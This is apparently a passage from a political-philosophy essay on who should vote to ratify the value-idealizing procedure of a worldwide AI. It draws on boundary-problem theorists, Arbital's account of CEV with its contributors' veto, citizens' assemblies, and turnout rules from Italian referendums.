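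Suppose a law requires anyone who builds an advanced AI in the United States to use the winning procedure. The law might bind only people who build one there, or it might bind everyone to use the procedure if they ever do. Who gets a vote depends on which interpretation is used.

| Whom the law binds | AI developer in California | Nurse in Ohio | Teacher in Accra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who meet both conditions | Vote | No vote | No vote |
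| Everyone, if they ever meet both conditions | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Everyone in the United States, if they ever build an advanced AI | Vote | Vote | No vote |

Only the last reading gives the electorate that supporters want. Goodin and Arrhenius object that choosing it for that reason is circular, since the principle was supposed to show why the electorate should stop at the border. This reading also gives the nurse a vote because she might one day build an AI herself, which is an odd reason. Goodin and Arrhenius similarly argue that people who eat sausages should have a say in a Bavarian law on sausage-making because bad sausages might poison them, not because they might become sausage-makers.

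On this reading too, a country's border does not cleanly separate people who are subject to its laws from people who are not. Most laws apply for as long as they stay in force, so the teacher in Accra could move to California, start a firm and come under the law. She would need two steps and the nurse only one, which arguably makes her less subject to the law but not wholly free of it. An Indian engineer who already lives in California comes under it now, so an electorate of citizens is too narrow even on the reading that most favors it. Some laws also bind foreigners directly. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists.

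Goodin and Arrhenius consider an argument from tort law for denying the teacher a vote. Someone who builds a house beside a factory that she knows emits fumes cannot demand compensation, and perhaps someone who moves to a country cannot complain about laws she knew about. But an AI that acts worldwide would affect the teacher in Accra even if she never moved.

### Whether the AI would subject people abroad

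Foreigners may be subject to the AI itself even if they are not subject to the law about building it. Goodin pointed out that states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply wherever the crime occurs. Miller replies that few non-Americans will have known that such laws covered them. He thinks subjection entitles a person to a vote only if it shapes her life, by opening and protecting some options while closing others.

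Kezia, a hypothetical woman, lives in a country that has no vote on how AI idealizes values, under a code that forbids women to travel alone. An AI following community reflection will not sell her a bus ticket. She has broken no American law and no American court has any interest in her, but the AI has closed off an option that mattered to her. By Miller's test, she is much more clearly subjected than a foreigner who doesn't know that a US drug law covers him.

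The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whose proposal Goodin and Arrhenius mention, would give a vote only to people who have a legal duty and are under the power of the institutions that enforce it. That might exclude Kezia, who has no duty under American law. But a state could then control foreigners without limit and not owe them a vote, as long as it imposed no legal duties on them.

Whether the all-subjected principle gives foreigners a vote depends on how the AI acts. If it only answers questions for whoever asks, or makes medicines cheaper, it affects foreigners without subjecting them, so the principle gives them no vote. But CEV is a proposal for an AI that acts on its own across the world, and such an AI would do much of what governments do. Goodin and Arrhenius note that people are also subject, in a looser sense, to decisions that involve no new law, such as a decision to go to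 war. They think people should control those decisions for the same reason they should control laws. This is partly why they merge the all-subjected principle into the all-affected one.

Miller would not necessarily give Kezia a vote. Where a state's laws reach too far, he would rather narrow their reach and have states control cross-border crime through reciprocal agreements. He also thinks that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without direct democratic control. His approach avoids a worldwide vote but does not let the developer countries decide for everyone. They would have to keep the AI within their own borders or negotiate with other governments, and Kezia's government might be among those that want to keep the code.

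### Elections and a shared political life

Miller's own argument for existing states is that they work well as democracies. He argues that political equality requires an equal chance to influence decisions as well as an equal right to vote. People are most likely to get that chance in a group that stays together and makes many decisions. Each member then wins some votes and loses others, as long as members' interests overlap enough that the same majority does not win every time. Democracy also needs solidarity. Solidarity encourages people to obey laws they dislike, because they expect others to do the same, and it discourages majorities from imposing policies that would divide the country.

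Song (2012), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory: Why the Demos Should Be Bounded by the State*, also argues that the state should bound the demos, because it secures the conditions of political equality, is the main site of solidarity and ties representatives clearly to the people they represent. She rejects a global electorate under a world state.

Miller's and Song's reasons do not fit both developer countries. China, which has about four fifths of the two countries' combined population, holds no competitive national elections. Americans and Chinese people also do not share a political life in which the losers of one vote can expect to win another. If the two countries voted separately, they might ratify different procedures. These reasons would support an American vote much better than a joint one, but the electorate would then be only 4 per cent of humanity.

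Even in the United States, a ratifying vote would lack the repeated decisions that Miller relies on. He says that people are unlikely to have equal influence over a single decision, because the minority normally loses. If the AI is hard to change once it is running, the minority may never get another chance. Americans who lost could at least win other American votes, such as those on taxes and schools, but Ghanaians could not. Solidarity among voters also does little for people who can't vote. Americans may have felt great solidarity with Nevada, but they still sent the fallout to Mexico.

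An older argument, the affinity principle, bases the right to vote on shared identity, so people who belong to the same nation or culture should decide together. In Bowman's collection, Goodin recalls that in the late nineteenth century the English jurist A. V. Dicey proposed a political union of the world's white Anglo-American peoples. H. G. Wells and Andrew Carnegie backed the idea, but the union never formed. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (Abizadeh 2012) argues that the search for a people that exists before politics leads to the nation and then to the ethnic group. In Abizadeh's view, the people of a democracy has no boundary in principle. Miller and Song can avoid his objection by valuing solidarity for its effects, and Miller leaves open whether political cooperation alone can produce enough of it.

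In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) objects that Abizadeh's view leaves the question of legitimacy undesirably open-ended. Rodin thinks a democratic state's legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. The American government may need only Americans' approval to govern Americans, but it is harder to see why their approval should settle how an AI governs Mexicans.

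Voters in the developer countries could still take foreigners seriously. Miller points out that a selection committee has to consider every job applicant impartially, even though the applicants don't sit on it. The voters might act as such a committee, especially if the winning procedure idealizes everyone's values, because foreigners' wishes would then count in the result. But committee members are not supposed to be candidates for the job, and the voters would have their own interests at stake. They would also be choosing between rival ideas of how to treat other people's wishes fairly. Miller warns that giving votes to a minority may change nothing, since the majority can carry on as before, but in this case the people without votes would be the majority.

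### Doing without a general principle

The political philosopher Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that no general principle settles who should decide. If money belongs to Marc, he should decide which charity gets it. A lecturer should set her own exam because that tends to produce good exams. A university department might hire by a vote of all its members or through a small committee, depending on which works better there. In each case the answer depends on the purpose of the practice and on what is feasible. A democratic vote is one arrangement among several and also needs justification.

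Valentini finds counterexamples to the all-subjected principle in ordinary life. You may keep a stranger out of your flat by force without giving him a say, and a teacher may tell her pupils to stay seated without putting it to a vote. Valentini thinks effects on people's interests usually matter to how a decision should be made, and only sometimes to who should make it.

In 2016 she was an Italian living in Britain and could not vote in either the Brexit referendum or the US presidential election. She thinks Donald Trump's election probably affected her more, since she could leave Britain, and did, but nobody could escape his presidency. Yet her exclusion from the Brexit vote troubled her more. She says this is partly because Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for US president would be unworkable. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding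 that she would keep the guarantees of EU citizenship, and the referendum let others change those terms without her.

One person's feelings about two votes are weak evidence, and Valentini admits that the complaint about broken terms is open to dispute, because every EU country had always been free to leave. Still, both considerations bear on a ratifying vote. Feasibility favours a developer country with working elections, which could vote sooner than the whole world could. The complaint about broken terms favours foreigners, who have built their lives expecting their own governments to govern them. Someone could reply that nobody promised them that American firms would not build such an AI. These considerations are hard to weigh by Valentini's method, because people voting on the menu would disagree about what the AI is for, whereas a university has a shared purpose of teaching and research.

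Organizers might start with the people they can easily include and add the rest later, but the first voters may not support adding the others. Goodin recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected those who gained the vote to help everyone else gain it. But once middle-class people had the vote, they wanted to preserve institutions they had been attacking.

### Deciding for yourselves without harming others

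Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would limit what a group may do instead of widening its membership. An individual may normally run her own life if she does not harm others, and he thinks any collection of people may likewise regulate their affairs together for their mutual benefit if they do not harm outsiders. Who belongs to the group is then arbitrary from a democratic point of view. Saunders would require a wider electorate only if the group cannot avoid harming outsiders.

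On this view, Americans could vote on the nuclear tests but could not send the fallout to Mexico. They could also choose a procedure for an AI that affected no one else, such as one that only advised American hospitals and settled American planning disputes. A powerful AI would find that condition much harder to meet. Its inventions might put foreign firms out of business, though ordinary trade does that too, and a country could do very little if every lost sale counted as an injury. A military advantage is more troubling, because a country with such an AI might be able to overwhelm its neighbours, who would have only its promise not to. The neighbours could object to that risk before any attack, just as Danes had reason to object to Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant even without an accident.

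If the AI acts abroad, the organizers also have to decide what counts as harm, and the procedures on the menu give different answers. Under light correction, the AI would treat refusing Kezia her bus ticket as a harm to her, since she wants to travel and has made no factual mistake. Under community reflection, it might treat overriding her community's code as the harm. The organizers could exclude any procedure that would permit injuries almost everyone recognizes, such as killing, maiming and theft. But that short list would not cover Kezia's complaint, which is the kind the procedures treat differently.

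The developer countries could meet Saunders's condition more safely by confining the AI to their own territory and accepting limits on how they use it against others. But they would then give up the worldwide AI that made a ratifying vote seem necessary. If they build the worldwide AI and cannot avoid injuring outsiders, Saunders's exception applies, and they can no longer defend a narrow electorate in this way.

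### The people who pay for the AI and build it

The developer countries could also claim the vote because they bear the cost and can enforce the result. This assumes that people who pay for something should control it, and that a vote is pointless if powerful people will ignore it. A commenter on the Arbital article on CEV argues that if the aim is to stop people from fighting over AI, the natural approach is to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Giving everyone alive equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

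The power to enforce a result does not make it fair, since the US government could also enforce a referendum that sent fallout to Mexico. The organizers do have a reason to seek the agreement of anyone who could block the plan, but they could give those parties a veto and still let other people vote. If people earn a vote by paying for the AI or working on it, the electorate should be the contributors, wherever they live, rather than everyone in the developer countries. A nurse in Ohio may have contributed no more to AI than a nurse in Canada.

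The contributors' veto in Arbital's account of CEV is a check by such a group. It has four steps:

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want, as CEV requires, and disregards any worry they would have about the coming check.
2. It does the same for the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. Their idealized selves accept or reject the first result as a whole.
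3. If they accept it, the AI acts on it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' idealized selves accept or reject the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors have to judge whether a result is too horrible to allow, and may not reject it in the hope of getting one they like better. Their weights might reflect what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or the share they did of what they could have done. On the last measure, a nurse who gave most of her savings could outweigh a billionaire who gave a small share of his.

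The check addresses the fear of a slave-owning majority. Contributors who found slavery monstrous would have little reason to allow it. Deferring to the majority would be unfair to the artificial people it enslaved, and contributors would not betray their supporters by refusing to defer, because in the example the majority never supported the project. Arbital also replies to people who object to the filter in step 3 that someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others cannot complain when others disregard him. And people can be fair without running a machine that they would regret having built.

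Actual contributors who saw the result might want to override it for selfish reasons, and using their idealized selves is meant to reduce that temptation. Arbital also suggests an even smaller electorate of one volunteer, who looks at the output and answers only yes or no. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information reaches the programmers.

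As a ratifying electorate, the contributors would have less power than the voters of a developer country, because they could refuse a result but not choose one. With only a veto, Americans could have stopped the nuclear tests but not moved them to the Mexican border. A refusal can still do harm, because it might deprive the rest of the world of a cure for cancer, and the people who wanted the cure could not overrule the refusal.

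The check also protects only the contributors' values. If a result suited them but horrified Kezia, she could not veto it, though she could make the same argument for having a veto. Arbital faces a similar difficulty, because the fear that other people's wishes might turn out to be horrible is also a reason for the AI to idealize only the contributors' values. Its reason for not doing so is that the builders want to be fair and to avoid a fight over who rules the world. People without a veto may think that fairness and peace require giving them one.

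It would also be hard to agree on who had contributed. Developers trained the leading AI systems on text by a vast number of people, most of whom never agreed to help. If that writing counts as a contribution, the contributors could outnumber US voters. Counting only money and paid work would give some people a veto over the future partly because they were rich enough to invest in AI.

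## Every living human as the electorate

If organizers cannot agree on who contributed to an AI, they could give everyone alive a vote. A nurse in Canada would then count as much as a nurse in Ohio or an investor in California. Arbital defends this boundary for the extrapolation base of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), treating "the people who are still alive" as a simple and obvious starting group. Only some of its reasons also apply to a ballot.

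### The circle of the living

The argument uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who need to coordinate often settle on whatever option stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar city may both head for the main railway station.

In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her idealized wishes rather than Bob's. To win Carol's support, she would have to argue that her idealized wishes are more likely than Bob's to match Carol's. Nobody has computed anyone's idealized wishes yet, so Alice has little evidence to offer. Bob has the same problem, so they may as well agree that the AI should extrapolate everyone's wishes.

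"Everyone" could still include the dead, and excluding them is hard to justify. Their wishes would be much less alien than those of animals or beings on other planets, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, helped by developing early theories of machine intelligence. Arbital leaves them out because the living take part in present politics and can oppose a project that ignores them, while the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot. If it would be fair to include the dead, a supermajority of the living's idealized wishes can add them later.

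Arbital uses similar reasoning about animals. Putting them in the base from the start would give them a fixed share of influence, even if people would decide on reflection that this was a mistake. Leaving them out would not settle how they are treated, because people's idealized wishes could still protect them. Arbital acknowledges that this reasoning alone would also let the contributors extrapolate only themselves, so it must be combined with the wish to be fair and to avoid a fight.

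But an electorate of every living human also includes people who can't fight, such as young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom doctors might one day revive. Arbital mentions that ignoring them would be shabby, that their relatives might take offence, and that exceptions would complicate a simple boundary.

The commenter who listed rival bases beneath the article says that none of them stands out enough to settle the argument. He imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. He could divide all resources equally among the living or leave things as they are, and people could fairly object to either. An equal share for every living person seems a neutral starting point only to someone who has already rejected the status quo.

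### From the base to the ballot

Including every living human is much less simple in a vote than for an AI that could extrapolate anyone's values. The AI would need little more than a date on which to count the living. A vote needs a voter roll, a way to reach people without papers, and a rule about children. Officials would have to make those rules, and people could dispute each of them. Giving ballots to an uncontacted tribe would end its isolation.

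Rivals are more likely to settle on an obvious boundary when they can't tell whom it will favour. A vote on how to idealize values also removes that ignorance. Alice cannot know what she would want after hearing every argument, but she knows which procedure she prefers today, and pollsters can find out what her neighbours prefer. If community reflection would win easily in her country but lose worldwide, she has a reason to hold out for a national vote, which she did not have when the question was whose wishes to extrapolate.

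The argument that living people can object to being excluded is stronger. If only Americans and Chinese people could vote, the other four fifths of humanity could resent it, and some of their governments could obstruct the project. But this argument is about keeping the peace, so it gives the strongest claim to a vote to those most able to disrupt it. A poor country that couldn't obstruct the project would have to appeal to fairness and to the fact that its people will live under the result. That last reason applies to nearly everyone in the electorate, but not to Ana, the 91-year-old who votes and dies before the AI does anything.

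CEV's provision for the dead does not carry over to a ratifying vote. Under CEV, the idealized wishes of living people would decide whether to include Szilard before the AI acted on the result. In a ratifying vote, people would vote once, with their current opinions, and the vote could not correct a mistake about who took part. The organizers could hold an earlier vote on admitting the dead, but someone would still have to cast a proxy vote for Szilard by guessing what he would have thought of three procedures devised after his death.

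Living voters could include the dead by choosing a procedure that idealizes their values as well. The ballot might list full extrapolation of the living and full extrapolation of everyone who has ever lived as separate options. This seems to suit the dead better than giving them votes, since their values may be worth having but they will not live with the outcome. However, the dead greatly outnumber the living, so weighting each person equally would give the dead most of the influence.

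### Whether humanity can act as a public

A worldwide electoral roll would not by itself make its members a public that can make decisions. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, distinguish who should belong to a demos, the people of a democracy, from whether those people can do what a demos has to do. They think all of humanity is a candidate on global issues because those issues affect everyone. To qualify, a group must also be capable of being organized democratically so that it can form views and act on them as a state does. Iraqis were a candidate in 2003, but after the invasion they were at first too divided to qualify.

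One requirement is that the group's preferences be consistent. They are inconsistent when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Hana, Ivo and Jun in the earlier table. In an example from List and Koenig-Archibugi, the world splits into equal thirds over whether all countries, only rich ones or none should cut greenhouse gas emissions, and each policy loses to another by two to one.

If everyone alive ranked the sample menu as Hana, Ivo or Jun does, in equal numbers, majority preferences would form a cycle, and a worldwide vote could not show what humanity wanted. List and Koenig-Archibugi think such cycles are less common than theorists once feared. Those theorists assumed that every combination of rankings is equally likely, and even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Studies of real preferences have found few cycles, but List and Koenig-Archibugi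 knew of no cross-country studies.

Consistent majorities are not enough either, so List and Koenig-Archibugi also ask for cohesion. If Ivo's camp grows to just over half of humanity, the cycle vanishes, because the majority always agrees with Ivo, and community reflection wins. Yet the three camps are as far apart as before, and the losers may be no readier to accept the result. Cohesion may require people to agree on some fundamentals, such as basic rights. Beyond that, they can disagree about the answer as long as they understand the question in the same terms.

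A simple test for this comes from the economist Duncan Black. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The procedures might be ordered by how far they depart from people's present wishes, with light correction at one end, community reflection in the middle and full extrapolation at the other. Hana and Ivo fit this order, but Jun, who likes light correction best and community reflection least, does not. No other order fits all three, so the largest group with single-peaked preferences is two thirds of the voters, and List and Koenig-Archibugi would put the whole electorate's closeness to single-peakedness at 2/3.

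If Jun came to see the choice as Hana and Ivo do, Jun would rank community reflection second, and it would then beat each of the other options by two to one. Black proved that whenever preferences are single-peaked, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the favourite of the middle voter on the line beats or ties with every other option.

But Jun may have a good reason for refusing the line. Light correction and full extrapolation both start from individuals, while community reflection starts from groups, and Jun may care mostly about that difference. If discussion led everyone to consider only how far an AI departs from present wishes, it would produce a clear winner by leaving out Jun's objection.

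Within countries, Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue with the help of briefings, do seem to bring people's rankings closer to a single line. For evidence across borders, List and Koenig-Archibugi turn to the negotiations over the International Criminal Court. Governments began in three camps:

- One group wanted a strong, independent court. Its second choice was a court under the UN Security Council, and its last choice was a weak court or none.
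- A second group feared that great powers would use a court against weaker states. It wanted a weak court or none, and preferred an independent court to one that the Security Council controlled.
- The third group wanted the Security Council in control, and preferred a weak court to a strong independent one.

An early vote might have defeated every option. After years of talks, in which campaigners and legal experts advised many of the smaller delegations, 120 governments voted in 1998 for a statute close to the first group's position. Seven voted against it and 21 abstained.

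That is encouraging, but the people who changed their minds were diplomats. List and Koenig-Archibugi use governments' positions as a proxy for their citizens' views, and call this a very imperfect measure. The diplomats had legal advice and reached the agreement over several years of meetings, which they attended as part of their job. Billions of voters would have neither the time nor the advice.

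### Doubts about global democracy

Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* identifies four claims in the common slogan that there can be no global democracy because there is no global demos. She accepts only the claim that global democracy is infeasible now. She rejects the claim that it is undesirable, because border controls and international property rules already coerce people everywhere, and climate change affects everyone. She also rejects the claim that it is permanently infeasible, because India and Canada show that very diverse populations can share a democracy, and members of the European Parliament tend to vote by party rather than by nation. She sees no reason to accept the fourth claim, that a global public could arise only through a struggle against a global tyrant.

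Valentini illustrates the present obstacle with an imaginary climate organization. In her example, Bangladesh and the Maldives are about to go under water, and a democratic vote requires polluters to make up for the harm, so the United States has to admit millions of refugees. She thinks such a vote is almost unthinkable today, and that the United States would probably refuse to comply anyway.

A ratifying vote would demand less in one respect, because it is a single decision that the firms building the AI would have to carry out, not every government on Earth. But those firms answer to a few governments, which could refuse, as the United States does in her example. The vote also has a deadline. The hope that humanity will slowly become a public is a good reply to people who call global democracy a fantasy, but it helps little here because someone may build the AI before that happens.

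The philosopher Thomas Christiano raises a different objection, described in a case study in the textbook *Issues in Political Theory* (2019). He argues that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes across all the issues they decide together. World trade accounts for perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others, so equal votes on trade would be unfair to people in the second group. Valentini answers that votes should be weighted by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose. She thinks people can agree about some stakes, since nobody could reasonably deny that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British. The ratifying vote is a harder case, because rival procedures measure stakes differently.

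However, Christiano's condition may fit this vote better than it fits trade. He favours equal votes among people who share what he calls a common world, where nearly all their fundamental interests are intertwined. Countries come close to this now, and although humanity as a whole does not, a single AI that acted everywhere on everyone's idealized wishes might bring it about. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, a 2016 essay on Christiano, rejects the argument from affected interests to global democracy because people in different countries do not at present depend on one another so much that they can treat each other justly only under a common legal order. Such an AI could also make them depend on one another to that degree.

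A global electorate could also create permanent minorities, according to the case study. The world's regions differ in culture and interests, and some might never be on the winning side. If there is only one vote, the danger is that a single defeat would have lasting effects. But according to the same case study, a larger electorate may instead help people who always lose at home, because they can find allies abroad. For example, Kezia, whose community's code forbids women to travel alone, might be outvoted in every national election. In a worldwide vote, she could side with women under similar codes in other countries and with men who dislike those codes.

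A voter would first need to hear about the menu of procedures from someone she trusted. National democracies have parties, unions and newspapers that explain what is at stake. Their global equivalents are weak, and according to the case study, elites would rule mostly unchecked without such institutions. The procedures are also harder to explain than a tax, and the firms building the AI would be best equipped to explain them.

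*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) questions whether the boundary problem is relevant to the case for global institutions, and calls it a distraction. It argues that we are more certain that racist exclusion from the electorate is wrong than we are of any theory of who the people are. It also argues that exclusion isn't wrong in itself, since universities reject job candidates whose research doesn't suit them. The article then challenges Abizadeh's view that foreigners should have a say in the border controls that coerce them. If denying them a say fails to respect their equality, it argues, then the state's whole legal system can no longer claim obedience on grounds of equality, even from its own citizens.

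This objection does not undermine Kezia's complaint, because she can cite what the AI would do to her. But it does show that failing to justify any smaller electorate is not enough to justify including everyone. A worldwide electorate requires separate reasons, such as fairness to people who will live under the AI and cannot leave.

### Votes by person and votes by state

Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, would rather build on agreements between states. He hopes for more centralized democratic institutions in the long run, but thinks trying to create a global federal state in the next couple of hundred years would be self-defeating. The main obstacle, in his view, is the enormous amount of information needed to run one well. He considers states, despite their faults, the best means so far of making power accountable to people.

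Under Christiano's scheme, a state may refuse an agreement if it has a reason that reasonable people could accept and proposes another way to reach the shared aim. It may not refuse if it only wants to benefit from others' efforts or if it rejects what nearly all scientists accept. The scheme usefully lets different groups of states try different methods. That works for reducing poverty, but a single worldwide AI would leave no room for a state to stay out and try something else. Christiano also considers a refusal unreasonable when it would wreck a common effort, as when some drivers insist on their own rules of the road. That comparison does not obviously fit a government that sincerely thinks full extrapolation would be a terrible mistake.

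If governments voted on the menu, votes would be counted very differently than if each person voted. The case study in *Issues in Political Theory* describes a hypothetical global assembly with one member per million people, or about 6,500 members. The vote on the International Criminal Court, in which 148 governments took part, is an example of one state, one vote.

| | Share of votes by person | Members out of 6,500 | Share of votes by state |
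|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 17% | about 1,100 | 0.7% |
| United States | about 4% | about 260 | 0.7% |
| A country of one million | about 0.015% | 1 | 0.7% |

Switching from one vote per state to one vote per person would multiply China's share of the vote by about 25 and the American share by about 6, and would divide the small country's share by about 44. Neither rule is neutral, because one vote per state gives a person in the small country far more influence than a person in China, while under one vote per person campaigners would never need to visit the small country.

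Voting by state also obscures what individuals want. Kezia's government might vote for community reflection on her behalf, and a country divided 51 to 49 would cast the same vote as a unanimous one. Christiano thinks states should ideally have bargaining power in proportion to their population and major stakes. He concedes that wealthier states often have more power in negotiations, and suggests that poor countries form coalitions, much as workers form unions.

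A count by person avoids this only where people can vote freely. Suppose a government controlled every ballot in a country of China's size, only two procedures were on offer, and turnout was the same everywhere. The government's choice would win unless more than 60 per cent of all other voters opposed it. If states voted instead, the same government would control one vote in 148. Requiring a majority of both people and states would limit the advantage from either count but cause more deadlock.

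### An assembly chosen by lot

Organizers could draw a few hundred people at random and let them study the options, rather than poll billions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) recommends such processes for decisions about AI, partly because they can work at any scale, including globally, and in places with poor population records. Somebody specifies the question and the population, and a representative group of that population deliberates and reaches a decision. An outside body with experience of running such assemblies usually organizes the process.

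An assembly would ease the worry about uninformed voters, since a few hundred people can spend weeks with experts and interpreters. It would also give everyone on the list the same chance of a seat, which is one in 6.5 million with 1,000 seats and the case study's 6.5 billion people. Most people would have no part in the decision, and those on the losing side might find the result easy to disown because they had never voted.

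Chance matters more in a small assembly. Suppose 52 per cent of humanity prefers light correction to full extrapolation, and nobody changes their mind during the discussion. A random assembly of 101 people would still choose full extrapolation about one time in three, and one of 1,001 people about one time in ten. A people of several million, making up a thousandth of humanity, would have only about one chance in ten of getting even one seat among 101. Organizers can reserve seats for small groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them.

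How much the assembly could settle depends on the power it is given. Ovadya and colleagues describe a scale on which an assembly only advises its sponsor, writes a decision that takes effect unless the sponsor vetoes it, or binds the sponsor. At higher levels, assemblies meet automatically under certain conditions, and further up, democratic bodies control when and how to use them. A ratifying vote would need at least a binding assembly. Ovadya and colleagues caution against giving that much power to a process that is unrepresentative, badly informed or easy to manipulate, because doing so would lock in a poor decision.

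Companies have so far stayed near the bottom of this scale. For its 2023 *Collective Constitutional AI* project, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. The company removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses in training a model it released.

That group could represent Americans well and still tell Anthropic nothing about Ghanaians. A lottery produces a sample that resembles the list it draws from, within the limits of chance, so anyone who wants a sample of humanity must first decide who belongs on the list and find them. Organizers who draw telephone numbers will miss people without telephones, and those who use government registers will miss people who were never registered. Some of the people selected will also be unable to attend, as Kezia would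 be if she won a seat in an assembly abroad and nobody would sell her a ticket to get there.

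## Those alive who cast no vote

Some of those alive during a global vote would be missing from the count, for very different reasons. Kezia wants to vote but has no way of getting there. Her neighbour Luka has a ballot but never fills it in. The organizers never sent one to her daughter Mina because she is six. Kezia's goat has an interest in how a powerful AI treats goats, and some AI systems may have interests too, but people disagree about whether an animal or a machine could have any claim to a vote.

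The groups that cast no vote are large. In Italy in June 2025, nearly 36 million registered voters did not vote in a set of national referendums. About 2.4 billion people, nearly three in ten of those alive, are under 18. People who cannot vote freely are harder to count, but China, which holds no competitive national elections, has about 1.4 billion people.

### What to do with silence

Four of the five Italian questions concerned employment law. The fifth would have let adults from outside the European Union apply for citizenship after living in Italy for five years instead of ten. This would have applied to about 2.5 million immigrants, according to Shelton (2025) in *Italy*, and they could not vote on it because they were not citizens.

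About 9.7 million people voted yes on citizenship and 5.2 million voted no, but an Italian referendum of this kind is void unless more than half of registered voters take part. Inside Italy, 14,071,701 of 45,997,941 voters took part, or 30.59 per cent, according to the interior ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sugli esiti della sperimentazione del voto fuori sede* (2025). Including Italians abroad, turnout was 29.9 per cent.

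Other rules would treat the people who stayed home differently. The table applies four of them to the citizenship question and to a 1999 referendum on abolishing the proportional part of Italy's electoral law. "The roll" means all registered voters.

| Rule for passing | Citizenship, 2025 | Electoral law, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| More yes votes than no votes | Passes, 65% to 35% | Passes, 92% to 8% |
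| Yes votes from more than half the roll | Fails, with 19% | Fails, with 43% |
| Yes votes from at least a quarter of the roll | Fails, with 19% | Passes, with 43% |
| More than half the roll takes part | Fails, with 29.9% | Fails, with 49.6% |

Counting only the votes cast leaves Luka out. Requiring yes votes from more than half the people on the roll counts him as a no. Under a turnout minimum, the rule Italy uses, his not voting helps defeat the proposal only if enough other people also don't vote.

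In 1999 turnout fell about 207,000 short of the quorum. If 210,000 more opponents had voted no, the referendum would have been valid and the proposal would have passed by 21.2 million votes to 2.2 million. Under the other three rules, extra no votes can never help a proposal pass.

The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, gives a starker example. Suppose 48 per cent of the electorate supports a proposal, 5 per cent opposes it and 47 per cent will not vote. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53 per cent and they lose heavily, but they win by staying home, which lowers turnout to 48 per cent.

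Italian politicians understand this. Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, went to a polling station in Rome in June 2025 to announce that she would not vote, and urged her supporters not to vote either. *Referendum 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Italian research foundation Istituto Cattaneo, uses polling-station results to estimate how each party's voters behaved in ten large cities. It estimates that in Rome about 85 per cent of the people who had voted for Meloni's party in 2024 did not vote on the citizenship question, and the rest voted no. Hardly any Democratic Party voters abstained.

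Meloni's call probably did not decide the outcome, since Istituto Cattaneo thinks past turnout and the polls already showed that the minimum would not be met. But the foundation traces a change to 1999, when it became clear that a little "strategic abstention" added to ordinary abstention was enough to make a referendum fail. Turnout fell short in two of the ten rounds of referendums before then and in seven of the eight afterwards.

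So we cannot conclude from the table that Italy would have eased its citizenship law under a simple majority, because many people who stayed home to void the vote would have come out to vote no. Even among Democratic Party voters in the large cities, 15 to 20 per cent voted no on citizenship, against their party's advice.

Evidence from other countries is similar. In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) studied referendums held in European Union countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that a turnout minimum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi describe a "quorum paradox", an extreme case in which expected turnout would exceed the minimum only if there were no minimum. In their model, organizers who want a given turnout should set the minimum at less than half of it.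 They also find that a turnout minimum does not always favour the status quo.

A minimum number of yes votes seems to do less damage than a minimum turnout. It had no visible effect on turnout in the European data, but in a laboratory experiment by Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), both rules reduced participation and made boycotts by supporters of the status quo much more likely, though the turnout minimum did so more. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* advises against both rules, but accepts a minimum of yes votes on matters of fundamental constitutional significance, which would surely include a ratifying vote.

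A worldwide turnout minimum would also help governments that wanted to block the vote. If a government with 17 per cent of the roll kept everyone at home, turnout in the rest of the world would have to exceed 60 per cent for the vote to count. If the rule instead required a minimum number of yes votes, that government could do no more harm by forcing a boycott than by forcing everyone to vote no.

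Italian voters answer yes or no, but this ballot would list three procedures, and each might have the support of a third of the roll. The organizers could find the winner first and then ask people to ratify or reject it. The second ballot would also have to state what happens if ratification fails. When an Italian referendum fails, the old law stays in force. If ratification fails and nobody builds the AI, treating Luka's silence as a no protects him from something he never agreed to. But if the developers then choose a procedure themselves, the same rule counts his silence in favor of letting them choose.

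### People the ballot never reaches

According to Istituto Cattaneo, the 1999 proposal fell short essentially because the roll contained many citizens living abroad, who do not vote in referendums. The turnout rule counted them, in effect, as opponents. A worldwide roll would contain far more such people. If the organizers list everyone they know to exist, Kezia helps to defeat every procedure on the menu because she could not find a bus. If they list only the people they can reach, they can make the threshold easier to meet by searching less thoroughly.

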